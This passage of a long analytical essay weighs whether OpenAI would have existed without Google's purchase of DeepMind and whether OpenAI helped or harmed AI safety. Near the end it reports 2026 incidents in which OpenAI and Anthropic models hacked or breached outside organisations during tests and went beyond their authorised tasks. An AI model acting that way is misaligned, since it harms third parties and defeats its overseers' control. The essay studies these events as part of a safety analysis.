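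Musk's later behaviour fits the sceptical view better. He founded xAI in 2023, when OpenAI was the leading company, so he did not need DeepMind as a rival to start an AI laboratory. Before the trial, when his lawyers wanted an expert to discuss human extinction, Judge Gonzalez Rogers called it ironic that Musk was creating a company "in the exact space" despite the risks, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). By 2023, though, investors had seen from ChatGPT that AI could make a lot of money. Musk would have needed a stronger reason to start a laboratory in 2015, and fear of a rival was a good one.

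### Brockman and Sutskever

Brockman had the clearest motive of his own. In an account written about a year after he left Stripe, long before any lawsuit, he said he had wanted to build intelligent programs since reading Alan Turing as a teenager. He already called AI his life goal when he left Stripe. In June 2015 he told Altman he planned to start an AI company within a year. Altman then said the YC project's purpose was "to build safe human-level AI", and Brockman decided he had found the right partner.

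In his account, Brockman mentions Google only as the maker of a translation app that he used to convince a sceptical friend that deep learning worked. He told the story again in September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and added that he had run a weekly reading group at Stripe on the long-term future of AI. He again left out Google's ownership of DeepMind. He may have preferred not to present his company as a reaction to a competitor, but he had given much the same reasons ten years earlier.

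Without OpenAI, Brockman would probably have started something in AI by the middle of 2016, which makes his plan a good example of a waiting cause. It might not have resembled OpenAI much, because he was planning a company, and he told Stratechery that the nonprofit was Altman's idea. He also needed researchers, since he was an engineer who was still learning what deep learning was.

Altman invited Musk, Brockman and several researchers to a dinner in Menlo Park that summer. The researchers included Sutskever, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano. The guests asked whether anyone could build a laboratory from scratch with the best people in the field, and concluded that it was "not obviously impossible". In another post, Brockman recalls that everyone arrived with ideas of their own but that Musk and Altman had the "crisp vision". Altman had therefore found people interested in a beneficial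 AI laboratory before he had an organisation to offer them. This suggests that the project was less dependent on any single founder, though some guests may have come because Musk would be there.

Sutskever would have been at Google Brain in all three alternative histories, because Google had hired him through DNNresearch before it bought DeepMind. None of his known reasons for leaving depended on DeepMind. But he was hard to recruit. Musk told the jury that Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin repeatedly tried to keep him at Google.

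Musk claimed credit for recruiting Sutskever. Altman had invited Sutskever to the dinner, and the YC AI draft already listed him as research director when Musk was supposed to be only an adviser. But the draft did not mean that Sutskever had committed, since Musk was still asking on the day of the launch whether he had given a firm answer. Keith Adams, who was also named in the draft, was no longer on the list of founders by December. Without Musk, OpenAI might have lost Sutskever, and other recruits might then have declined too.

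### Who paid

Musk told the jury that he had "provided all of the initial funding". According to Bloomberg, he gave $38 million in quarterly donations and rent. OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*). Altman testified that Musk gave 28% of the nonprofit's funding from 2015 to 2020, according to California Insider, a figure that matches the tax filings.

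Subtracting Musk's money from the $133 million total leaves about $95 million, close to the $100 million that Altman and Brockman originally planned to raise. On these totals, OpenAI could have afforded their first plan without him.

The totals don't show when the money arrived. Altman testified that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring" when Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017. TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a copy of a live blog from the trial, reports that OpenAI then raised just under $50 million in 2018, half its target. So roughly half of the other donors' money may have arrived that year, after OpenAI had become well known. Musk gave much of his money earlier, when OpenAI had few results to show, and he probably paid for a large part of its first two years.

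Altman could have approached many of the other donors himself. The large donors in 2018 included Reid Hoffman's foundation, Amazon Web Services, Gabe Newell and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. Altman had wanted Moskovitz on his governing board in June 2015. When Musk left the board, OpenAI announced several new donors, including Newell and Jaan Tallinn, and said that Hoffman was giving significantly more. At least some of these people did not need Musk's presence to give money, though some may have needed the reputation that his money had helped OpenAI build.

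Pledges are a poor guide to what Altman could have raised alone. TechStory went through the tax filings and found that YC Research, which the founders had listed as a donor, never gave OpenAI anything. Altman's own contribution was a $3.75 million loan, which he later forgave.

But a small laboratory was cheap to start, so Musk's money mattered more for how fast OpenAI grew than for whether anyone could found it. OpenAI's first nine employees earned about $275,000 each after Altman raised their pay, or roughly $2.5 million a year in total. Altman's loan alone would have covered their pay for eighteen months, though not the cost of computing. At the launch, the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the $1 billion in the next few years, according to the text that Conn reposted.

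Musk also brought connections. He testified that he was the only one who could get Microsoft's Satya Nadella to pick up the phone, and that OpenAI relied on his relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for computing power. Altman ran the best-known start-up programme in Silicon Valley and could presumably have reached both men eventually. Altman nevertheless told the jury that Musk had been a "critical contributor", and his testimony deserves weight because Musk was suing him.

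### Whether Google Brain would have been enough

Google still has Google Brain in all three alternative histories, the two where DeepMind exists outside Google and the one where it doesn't exist. Brain had far more computing power than OpenAI, employed many of the researchers OpenAI wanted to hire, and answered to Page. That was probably enough reason to start OpenAI for anyone who mainly worried about Google's money and talent. Altman's first email named only Google, and it would need almost no changes to make sense in a world without DeepMind.

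Google without DeepMind would have alarmed Musk less. In the emails released so far, he twice accused DeepMind of wanting to rule the world, and none of the founders said that about Google Brain. In court he recalled founding OpenAI as a "counterpoint" to DeepMind, according to Law360. Brain's researchers improved Google's translation and image search, and Musk would have had to work out for himself that they might also build AGI. His arguments with Page might have helped him see this, since Page looked forward to digital minds whether or not DeepMind built them.

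Google was willing to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for an AGI laboratory in 2014. If it had not bought DeepMind, it might have spent some of that money on expanding Google Brain or hiring other people who wanted to build AGI. Brain would then have become more like the DeepMind that Musk feared, perhaps a year or two later.

Google Brain alone was probably enough of a threat to motivate Altman but not Musk, at least in 2015. Someone would have proposed OpenAI even without the DeepMind purchase, but it is much less certain that anyone would have paid for its first two years.

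### Musk as DeepMind's backer

The premise is most plausible if Musk's attempt to stop the sale succeeds. In that scenario, he and his friends invest in DeepMind, it remains independent, and he regards it as his own counterweight to Google. When Altman writes to him in May 2015 about starting a laboratory, Musk has a financial and personal reason to say that DeepMind already is that laboratory. Altman might join him, or go ahead without his money and compete with both Google and DeepMind for staff.

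DeepMind would have had some trouble staying independent. Everything Musk gave to OpenAI over about five years would have covered only about a month of DeepMind's expenses in 2017. An independent DeepMind would have been smaller, but it would still have needed other investors or a buyer before long. Google could still have bought it in 2016.

Musk might also have fallen out with Hassabis. He left OpenAI after failing to get control of it, and DeepMind's founders were at least as attached to running their own company as OpenAI's were. If they had quarrelled in 2016 or 2017, Musk might have turned to Altman then and founded OpenAI to compete with an independent DeepMind. Preventing the sale could therefore have only delayed OpenAI's founding.

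The cost of competing in AI research was rising so quickly that a delay would have changed what kind of laboratory was possible. A laboratory founded in late 2015 could operate as a nonprofit on a modest budget for two years while it built a reputation. By late 2017, a new laboratory would have needed far more money at once and would probably have begun as an ordinary company.

### An estimate

The chance that OpenAI would have been founded if Google had not bought DeepMind depends on what counts as OpenAI. A loose definition would include any laboratory started by the end of 2017 that openly aimed at AGI, had several of the same founders and presented itself as an alternative to the big technology companies. The YC AI described in the November draft would meet this definition, but an ordinary AI start-up run by Brockman would not.

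Such a laboratory needed someone to propose it, enough money and some leading researchers. The percentages in the first three rows below are assumptions chosen to reflect the evidence about the founders. The last two rows are calculated from them.

| | Another company buys DeepMind | DeepMind stays independent | Nobody founds DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone proposes it (assumed) | 90% | 80% | 80% |
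| Enough money (assumed) | 80% | 65% | 70% |
| Leading researchers (assumed) | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| All three, if unrelated | 58% | 36% | 42% |
| All three, if linked as closely as possible | 80% | 65% | 70% |

OpenAI is least likely to have found funding if DeepMind had stayed independent, because Musk might have been spending his money on DeepMind. Someone would probably have proposed a new lab in every scenario, since Altman and Brockman each had their own reasons for wanting to start something in AI.

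Multiplying the three percentages gives the right answer only if they are independent. In 100 imagined histories where another company buys DeepMind, the laboratory lacks a proposer in 10, money in 20 and researchers in 20. If these failures are independent, about 58 histories still produce a laboratory. But the failures could also overlap. If the 20 histories without money are the same 20 without researchers, and include the 10 without a proposer, then 80 histories produce one.

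In reality, the failures would have overlapped a good deal. Musk supplied money and helped recruit Sutskever, so losing him would have hurt both funding and recruitment. Researchers are easier to hire when a laboratory has money, and donors prefer to give to a laboratory that has famous researchers. Excitement about deep learning made all three more likely. The answer should therefore lie between the last two rows, perhaps near the middle. That would be about 70% if another company buys DeepMind, 50% if it stays independent and 55% if nobody founds it.

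If Google had not bought DeepMind, the chance that a laboratory like OpenAI would have been founded is around 60%, and the chance that none would have been is about 40%. This assumes that DeepMind was somewhat more likely to be sold to another buyer than to stay independent. Neither figure is very reliable, because small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot. In the scenario where another company buys DeepMind, reducing each assumed probability by ten percentage points lowers the bottom of the estimated range from 58% to 39%.

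The estimate depends even more on what counts as OpenAI. If only the OpenAI of December 2015 counts, a nonprofit with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and Sutskever as research director, then the money has to come with Musk and the researchers have to include Sutskever. Halving both assumptions to allow for this lowers the range with another buyer from 58–80% to 14–40%. People who say OpenAI would have been founded anyway and people who say it needed Google's purchase of DeepMind may therefore both be right, if the former mean a laboratory of that general kind and the latter mean the one Musk and Altman announced.

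## Whether OpenAI's existence helped or harmed AI safety

OpenAI's effect on AI safety is easiest to judge by comparing what happened with a world in which Google kept DeepMind and nobody started a laboratory like OpenAI, although somebody might well have. Google would still have had competitors, since Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu all did serious AI research in 2015, though none pursued AGI as openly as DeepMind did.

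People in this dispute also mean different things by safety. Some mainly fear that developers will lose control of a powerful AI system. Others fear that the developers will keep control and use the system to dominate everyone else. A second AGI laboratory makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it may leave both laboratories less time to learn how to control what they build.

### A lead or a race

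In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a simple version of the case against OpenAI. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, he said that Hassabis had planned to reach AGI first and use Google's lead to work on safety. He said Musk, Altman and Sutskever did not trust Hassabis with that much power, so they started a competitor and ruined the plan. Kokotajlo did not work at DeepMind, so his account of the plan is second-hand.

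A lead is valuable because testing takes time. A laboratory that is two years ahead of everyone else when its systems become dangerous can spend most of those two years on tests and still finish first. If a rival is only three months behind, the laboratory can test for only about three months before it risks being overtaken, and it has to guess whether the rival will stop to test too. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applies this reasoning to DeepMind and argues that a credible close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone.

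Stuart Russell made a similar point at the trial. He told the court that whichever company developed AGI first would have a large and growing advantage, and that this "winner take all" struggle was a threat to humanity, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Musk's lawyers were paying him $5,000 an hour, but he had been warning about AI since before OpenAI existed. His argument also partly supports OpenAI's founders. If the winner takes everything, it matters a great deal who wins, so they had a reason to compete with Google.

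The harshest accusation came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. He wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation", and that everything else its participants had done in their lives was "a rounding error" compared with the harm. His comments set off a long online debate, *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, in which several people asked what cooperation he meant.

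There was some cooperation in the field before OpenAI was founded. In January 2015 Musk, Sutskever and DeepMind's three founders attended the Puerto Rico conference, and four months later Altman proposed a competing laboratory to Musk. But the people who got along in Puerto Rico were a small part of the field. Facebook, Baidu and most university researchers had not promised to wait for DeepMind. One participant in the debate doubted that cooperation would have lasted until 2021 even without OpenAI. Another pointed out that countries barely manage to cooperate on nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, where cheating is slower and more expensive.

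A third participant, who thought OpenAI had done harm, argued that two leading laboratories are much harder to coordinate than one, but conceded that more would plausibly have appeared anyway before the critical period. That seems right, and it means Yudkowsky's charge is too strong. Without OpenAI, DeepMind would probably have remained the only leading AGI laboratory for longer, but it could not have counted on staying alone until it had built AGI. Musk has since said in an interview that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, sped up AI, which he had not intended.

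### The dispute over openness

Critics of OpenAI first objected to its promise to share its work. Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published the essay *Should AI Be Open?* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves time. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him a head start, which he loses if he publishes his designs and Dr. Amoral downloads them.

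Alexander stated the two assumptions the argument depends on. He thought that AI might go through a "hard takeoff", improving from animal level to far beyond human level within weeks or months, and that people might find such a system very hard to control. He wrote that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, who owns it is the main problem and OpenAI's approach makes the most sense.

Alexander also considered the outcome OpenAI's founders were trying to avoid, in which Google secretly builds an AI more powerful than the American government. He preferred constitutional government to rule by Larry Page, but he did not think rule by Page would be nearly as bad as human extinction. Musk gave much more weight to the danger of one company controlling AI, and evidence could not settle that disagreement.

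People in the field had told Alexander that competition was already intensifying, so quickly that a careful team might not keep up. He wondered whether OpenAI was "an act of desperation" by people who had noticed this. His sources are anonymous, but he was writing in the week after the launch, before OpenAI had done anything. If his sources were right, OpenAI joined a race that was already under way in 2015.

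On 2 January 2016 somebody emailed Musk a link to the essay. People often attribute the email to Hassabis, but the sender's name is redacted in *OpenAI Email Archives*. The sender told Musk that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" and might increase the danger to the world, and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman the same morning.

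Sutskever did not dispute Alexander's logic, and answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he wrote, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied, "Yup".

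This answer deals with the worst case, in which OpenAI publishes the design of a dangerous machine, but it relies on OpenAI recognising in time that it is close to building one. In the meantime, OpenAI was sharing its research to compete for staff. The founders had also been telling interviewers that anything they developed would be available to everyone. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a more careful answer for a *Wired* fact-checker, saying that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later.

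Nick Bostrom thought that openness about safety methods and goals was probably helpful, but that openness about source code and science could make the competition so close that nobody could win while taking any safety measures, according to an abstract quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016). Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would require computing on a large scale, so Dr. Amoral could download a design but would still need the machines to run it. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that people who worked on AI safety disagreed among themselves, and that many had good reason to fear a concentration of power over AGI and its values.

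OpenAI became less open, much as Sutskever had expected. It did not publish the weights of GPT-3, the learned numbers people would need to run the model on their own computers. Much of its early openness made little difference, because researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already presenting their work at conferences and posting it online. Google published the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, in 2017.

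Other companies probably learned what was worth trying from OpenAI's most consequential publications. The GPT papers showed that language models became much more capable as they grew, and OpenAI's work on scaling laws described how performance improved with more data, more computing power and larger networks. A participant in the online debate about Yudkowsky's charge argued that these results drew new companies into the race. Anyone with enough money could use them without OpenAI's code. Somebody else would presumably have found the same patterns, but few large laboratories were looking for them as hard as OpenAI was. This is close to the harm Bostrom described, and it could happen without a hard takeoff.

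### ChatGPT and Google's response

AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic, a company started by former OpenAI staff, was about to release something similar. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Hassabis told him "This is wartime" five months after the release.

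Google responded by merging Google Brain and DeepMind, a move that Patel, in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, links to ChatGPT's success and a renewed threat from Microsoft in search. DeepMind and Anthropic had earlier been cautious because they worried that chatbots would be abusive or make things up, according to Rosa Del Mar's summary of an interview with Mallaby. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and let him veto direct quotations, and Hassabis had an interest in presenting DeepMind as the careful laboratory that others forced into a race. But the general account is probably right, because Google had held back its chatbots and the merger is publicly documented.

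OpenAI had already influenced DeepMind through its staff. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, describes DeepMind's leaders as paying little attention to the first GPT models. They expected AGI to come from agents that learned in virtual worlds. Geoffrey Irving then moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and told his new colleagues they were falling behind. In 2020 he helped start DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, and later led work on a chatbot called Sparrow, which helped lead to Google's Gemini models. Hassabis had thought Sparrow's method was too easy to work.

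Without OpenAI, Google would probably still have released a chatbot eventually, because it had the transformer and some very good language researchers at Google Brain. But Anthropic, which supposedly frightened OpenAI into hurrying, came out of OpenAI, so neither company would have been there to push Google. A delay of one to three years seems plausible, although that is a guess.

Defenders of a faster pace reply that delay can make things worse. If researchers hold back while chips get cheaper and more plentiful, someone could later use all that hardware at once, and AI could improve too suddenly for anyone to adapt. People who work on AI call this unused potential an "overhang". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, argued that the world was safer if training a transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a field already spending heavily could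 not suddenly multiply its spending.

This reply is weaker because the supply of chips depends on demand. ChatGPT drew many billions of dollars into AI, and companies spent much of it on more chips and data centres. *What just happened?* reports that Altman also told colleagues that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang. He then planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. His plans don't refute the argument, but they suggest that it didn't guide OpenAI.

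Google later put pressure on OpenAI as well. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that Gemini became good enough to cause a "code red" at OpenAI. By August 2026 Google was behind again and had missed three release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) treats the delays as a sign that Google was losing ground to OpenAI and Anthropic, not that it was being cautious. Competition has therefore given each company a reason to hurry, as opponents of OpenAI's founding had predicted.

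### What OpenAI may have improved

OpenAI's founders wanted to keep any single company from controlling AGI, and so far no company does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all among the leading developers, and each loses customers and staff when the others do better. Without OpenAI, Anthropic would not exist, at least in its present form, and Google's lead in 2022 would have been much larger. So OpenAI probably deserves a good deal of credit for this, even if Facebook or a Chinese company would eventually have caught up with Google.

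It is less clear how much the outcome helps. A counterweight doesn't help much if the people who run it want the same power, a worry Brockman and Sutskever raised when they wrote to Musk about an "AGI dictatorship". Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death. Musk's lawyers used testimony from several former colleagues to attack Altman's honesty. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* concludes that neither side offered a reassuring story about AI governance. Still, three companies led by people with ordinary faults may be safer than one, because staff, customers and governments have alternatives to any one of them.

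#### Learning from human preferences

OpenAI's researchers also did important early work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a program at work and asked which clip was better. They trained a separate network to predict the answers, and trained the program to behave in ways that the network scored highly. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot could do a backflip, a movement that is easy to recognise but hard to define in code.

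DeepMind employed several of the authors, including Shane Legg, and the OpenAI authors could probably have done similar work at Google. One of them, Dario Amodei, had been lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 while he was at Google Brain. The research did not depend on OpenAI's existence, though OpenAI may have given it more attention and computing power than Google would have.

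The same method also helped turn language models into products. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, and raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. *What just happened?* treats this as evidence that the alignment work sped up the race, since a laboratory that cared only about better products would have done much the same research. Christiano disagrees, and thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it to imitate good conversations. The InstructGPT result suggests that learning from preferences did make a difference to users, so the research counts both for and against OpenAI in judging its effect on safety.

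#### Anthropic

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI's existence mattered more to Anthropic's founding than to the preference research, because the founders had met or worked together at OpenAI and their disagreement with its leaders gave them a reason to leave. Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out but did not release it. The former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher credits Anthropic for that decision and for the early work of Chris Olah's team on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

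He is much more critical of the rest. Anthropic also built stronger models and described much of that work as alignment research. At OpenAI, Amodei had led the effort to scale up GPT-3, partly by arguing that safety researchers needed more capable models to study. On this view, Amodei helped create the race that Anthropic now says it has to win. Anyone who counts Anthropic as a benefit of OpenAI should therefore also count how much Anthropic sped up AI development. Many of Anthropic's safety researchers could have worked at Google, but they would have had less influence over what Google released.

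#### Earlier scrutiny

ChatGPT let millions of people learn what language models could do and where they failed. Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity* says that ChatGPT's arrival "sparked a kind of existential reckoning". Less than a year later, the British government held the first international summit on AI safety. Governments might have paid little attention to a stronger system that Google kept for internal use, and outside researchers could not have tested it.

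Someone would have released a popular chatbot eventually, so OpenAI can take credit only for doing it sooner. If the first had come from Google two or three years later, the public would have met a more capable system and had less time to get used to it, which is a real argument for early release. But ChatGPT brought investment to AI as well as scrutiny, and the investment had an effect sooner. Companies have built several generations of models since 2022, while most of the safeguards people discuss are still voluntary or only proposed.

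The plans are modest, including Hassabis's own. He has suggested that leading laboratories share models with a standards body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. One critic quoted there asked whether a company could avoid review by never releasing a model and using it internally to build better ones.

### The record in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up after it lost control of them during a security test, according to MyJoyOnline. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause after more of its agents had gone beyond their limits, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). It also withheld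 a model planned for release in October because internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

These events support the case for harm, because OpenAI's founders had called safety a first-class requirement and its systems still injured an outside company. But other laboratories have had such problems too. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations* (2026). In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta, formerly Facebook, had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch* (2026).

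The number of reported incidents is a poor basis for ranking the companies, because a laboratory that tests its models harder, or is more honest about the results, will report more. Anthropic is also of limited use as an independent comparison, since former OpenAI staff founded it and its methods resemble OpenAI's. Still, the similar failures suggest that the trouble comes from how companies now train and test AI agents rather than from something peculiar to OpenAI. If Google had been alone in the field and had built equally capable agents, it would probably have had some of the same trouble, though perhaps some years later.

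The pauses are mildly encouraging because they show that a leading company can stop while its rivals are close behind. A simple version of the racing argument would predict that this never happens. But OpenAI stopped after its systems had already done damage, when continuing also risked lawsuits and new regulation. Its critics worried more about what a company would do when harm was only possible and it knew that a rival would overtake it if it waited.

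Some of the people who started the race now want more cooperation. Musk proposed in July that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* (2026). In 2015 he could have discussed these issues with just Google and DeepMind, but he gave up after one meeting of the safety council.

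### Google without a strong rival

Whether OpenAI did more good than harm depends mostly on what Google would have done with a longer lead. If Google had used the extra years to make AI controllable and then shared the benefits, founding OpenAI was a serious mistake. If Google had instead built AGI in private with little oversight, OpenAI may have prevented something worse than a race.

Google's conduct before ChatGPT is the best available evidence of how it would have handled AGI, since it had a strong position and did not rush to use it. But Google held back chatbots mostly because it worried about embarrassing answers. It also earned most of its money from search, which a chatbot might have replaced. Those motives would not necessarily have made it slow to use an AGI that could make far more money than search.

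DeepMind does not seem to have used much of its lead to work on safety either. According to *What just happened?*, by a former employee who joined in 2018, Hassabis then had almost all the executive power, and Legg, the co-founder who had warned longest about AGI, seemed to have been pushed aside. Legg had recently founded a technical safety team. He had also founded a secretive team to work on AGI itself, which some of the former employee's friends called the "danger team". Both teams had trouble recruiting because few people at DeepMind took AGI seriously. This is one person's recollection, but he was on the safety team and had no obvious reason to make it look weak. More time might have produced more safety research, but mostly if DeepMind had also changed its priorities.

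A longer lead might also have produced a different kind of AI. DeepMind's AGI team was training agents in simulated worlds, where they learned by trial and error instead of from human writing. Some researchers argued that language models were a safer route to AGI. If they were right, OpenAI sped up the race but also moved Google towards a safer technology. The former employee suspects that people mostly used this argument to justify what they already wanted to do, and he points out that the same laboratories soon added trial-and-error training to their language models. Any such benefit is therefore probably small by now.

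Google's institutions give little reason for confidence. The safety council met once. According to Mallaby, Hassabis spent years on plans for independent boards, governance charters and even a partial separation from Google, but all of them failed. Hassabis may have sincerely intended to use a lead for safety, as Kokotajlo says, but Google had refused to bind itself to doing so. Page, who controlled Google with Sergey Brin, looked forward to digital beings succeeding humanity.

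In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chairman. Some outsiders blamed competition. The entrepreneur Dan Shipper wrote that Google needed to catch up in coding, while Hassabis cared more about long-term research, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Google did not attribute the change to delayed models. If Shipper is right, competition led DeepMind to lose the leader many safety researchers would have trusted most, which counts against OpenAI. But the change also shows that Google could always have replaced him, so a plan that depended on him being in charge when AGI arrived would not have been very secure even if OpenAI had never existed.

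### The range of defensible judgements

People who mainly fear losing control of AI, and who think Google alone would have moved several years more slowly, can reasonably conclude that OpenAI did great harm. There is good evidence that OpenAI sped up AI development, and most of the alignment work that might offset this could have happened at Google. But if Facebook, a Chinese company or another start-up would soon have challenged Google, the harm was much smaller, because OpenAI only made the race start earlier.

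Someone who is more afraid of concentrated power can reasonably believe that OpenAI did some good on balance. They have to believe that Google's internal checks would have failed, which the record supports, and that having several companies near AGI restrains each of them, which nobody has tested with a system powerful enough to matter. A nearly neutral view is also defensible if the extra years would mostly have been wasted.

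The evidence does not support near-certainty in either direction. Yudkowsky would need to show that a careful, cooperative DeepMind was likely to stay ahead and in control until the end, and Google's treatment of its own safety board makes that doubtful. OpenAI's defenders would need to show that the benefits they credit to it would not have happened without it, and several would have. Moderate harm seems a little easier to defend than moderate benefit, because what Google did after ChatGPT can be observed, whereas the abuse of power that OpenAI may have prevented never happened and can't be measured. A reader who trusts Google less than Alexander did in 2015 could reasonably conclude the opposite.

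## How much of OpenAI belongs in DeepMind's record

Someone who has decided how good or bad OpenAI has been for AI safety still has to decide how much of that to put down to DeepMind. The simplest accounting rule counts OpenAI only to the extent that DeepMind made it likelier:

Net record = DeepMind's own effect + (chance of OpenAI with DeepMind at Google − chance of OpenAI without it) × value of OpenAI

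DeepMind's own effect is the good it did for AI safety minus the harm, leaving OpenAI out. OpenAI's value can be positive or negative.

There is no scale for measuring AI safety, so these units are invented. Suppose that DeepMind's own effect is +10, and that Google's ownership of DeepMind raised the chance of OpenAI being founded by 50 percentage points. Half of OpenAI's effect then counts toward DeepMind's record. If OpenAI's effect is −20, DeepMind's net record is 0. If it is +20, DeepMind's net record is +20, even though DeepMind did the same work in both cases.

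The break-even value is the value of OpenAI at which DeepMind's record comes to zero. Solving 10 + 0.5V = 0 gives V = −20, so DeepMind's record is positive if OpenAI did less than 20 units of harm. In general, the break-even value is minus DeepMind's own effect divided by the difference the purchase made to the chance of OpenAI being founded. Since OpenAI exists, someone looking back can set that chance with the purchase to 100%. With the rough estimate of 60% for the chance without the purchase, the difference is 0.4 and the break-even value is −25. If the difference was only 0.1, the break-even value is −100, which is ten times the size of DeepMind's own effect.

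"Without" has to mean the same thing throughout the calculation. Judging whether it was good that DeepMind existed means comparing the actual world with one where nobody founded it, so all of its research counts, while judging the sale means comparing the actual world with one where DeepMind had a different owner and did much of the same research anyway. Suppose DeepMind would have achieved +7 of its +10 under another owner, and OpenAI is worth −20. If OpenAI had a 55% chance of appearing in a world without DeepMind, DeepMind's existence scores +1 (10 − 0.45 × 20). If it had a 60% chance in a world without the sale, the sale scores −5 (3 − 0.4 × 20). Two people who agree on all these numbers could therefore reach different verdicts if one is judging the company and the other the sale.

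The rule also assumes that OpenAI would have been worth the same in either world. That is doubtful, because a counterweight to Google is more useful when Google owns DeepMind.

### If OpenAI would only have come later

People who say that OpenAI would have happened anyway often mean that it would have happened later. If so, DeepMind is responsible only for the effects of OpenAI starting earlier. Suppose that without DeepMind, OpenAI would certainly have appeared two years later, and that the two extra years account for −4 of OpenAI's −20. Counting that −4 brings DeepMind's record down to +6.

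Now suppose there was a 50% chance of a two-year delay and a 50% chance of no OpenAI at all. DeepMind is then responsible for −12 (0.5 × −4 + 0.5 × −20), and its record is −2. This is slightly worse than the 0 in the first example, which assumed that OpenAI would have appeared on time if it appeared at all.

A two-year head start could matter a great deal if it determined which companies led the field, or very little if the others caught up.

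Courts treat timing differently from the accounting rule. *Causation in the Law* (Moore 2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a fire that burns down a house shortly before a second fire arrives that would have burned it down too. Courts hold the person who started the first fire liable for the house. Under the accounting rule, that person would be liable only for making the house burn down slightly sooner.

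### When several parties were necessary

In May 2023, Musk told CNBC that he was the reason OpenAI existed, according to Berger (2023), in *Elon Musk has regrets about ChatGPT, saying he’s a ‘huge idiot’*. Three months earlier, Altman had written that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of OpenAI's harshest critics, had helped DeepMind get funded and was "critical in the decision to start openai", in a tweet reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). The newsletter took this as a retort to Yudkowsky's criticism, so Altman may have been exaggerating.

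Musk and Altman could both be right, because OpenAI may have needed several people and events. The but-for test then gives each one credit or blame for all of OpenAI. In an example from *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), Alice and Bob each donate $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. The project needs both donations, so each donor can claim all 15 units, and the claims add up to 30. Similarly, if OpenAI is worth −20 and needed Musk, Altman, Sutskever and the DeepMind purchase, each is assigned −20, for a total of −80.

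The separate totals can also add up to less than the actual harm. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first copy does all the damage. Under the but-for test, none of them is to blame, because if any one of them had held back, the other nine would still have released it.

The arithmetic is correct in both cases. A but-for figure describes what would have happened if one party had acted differently and the others had acted the same. It is not meant to divide a total among them.

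#### Sharing the total

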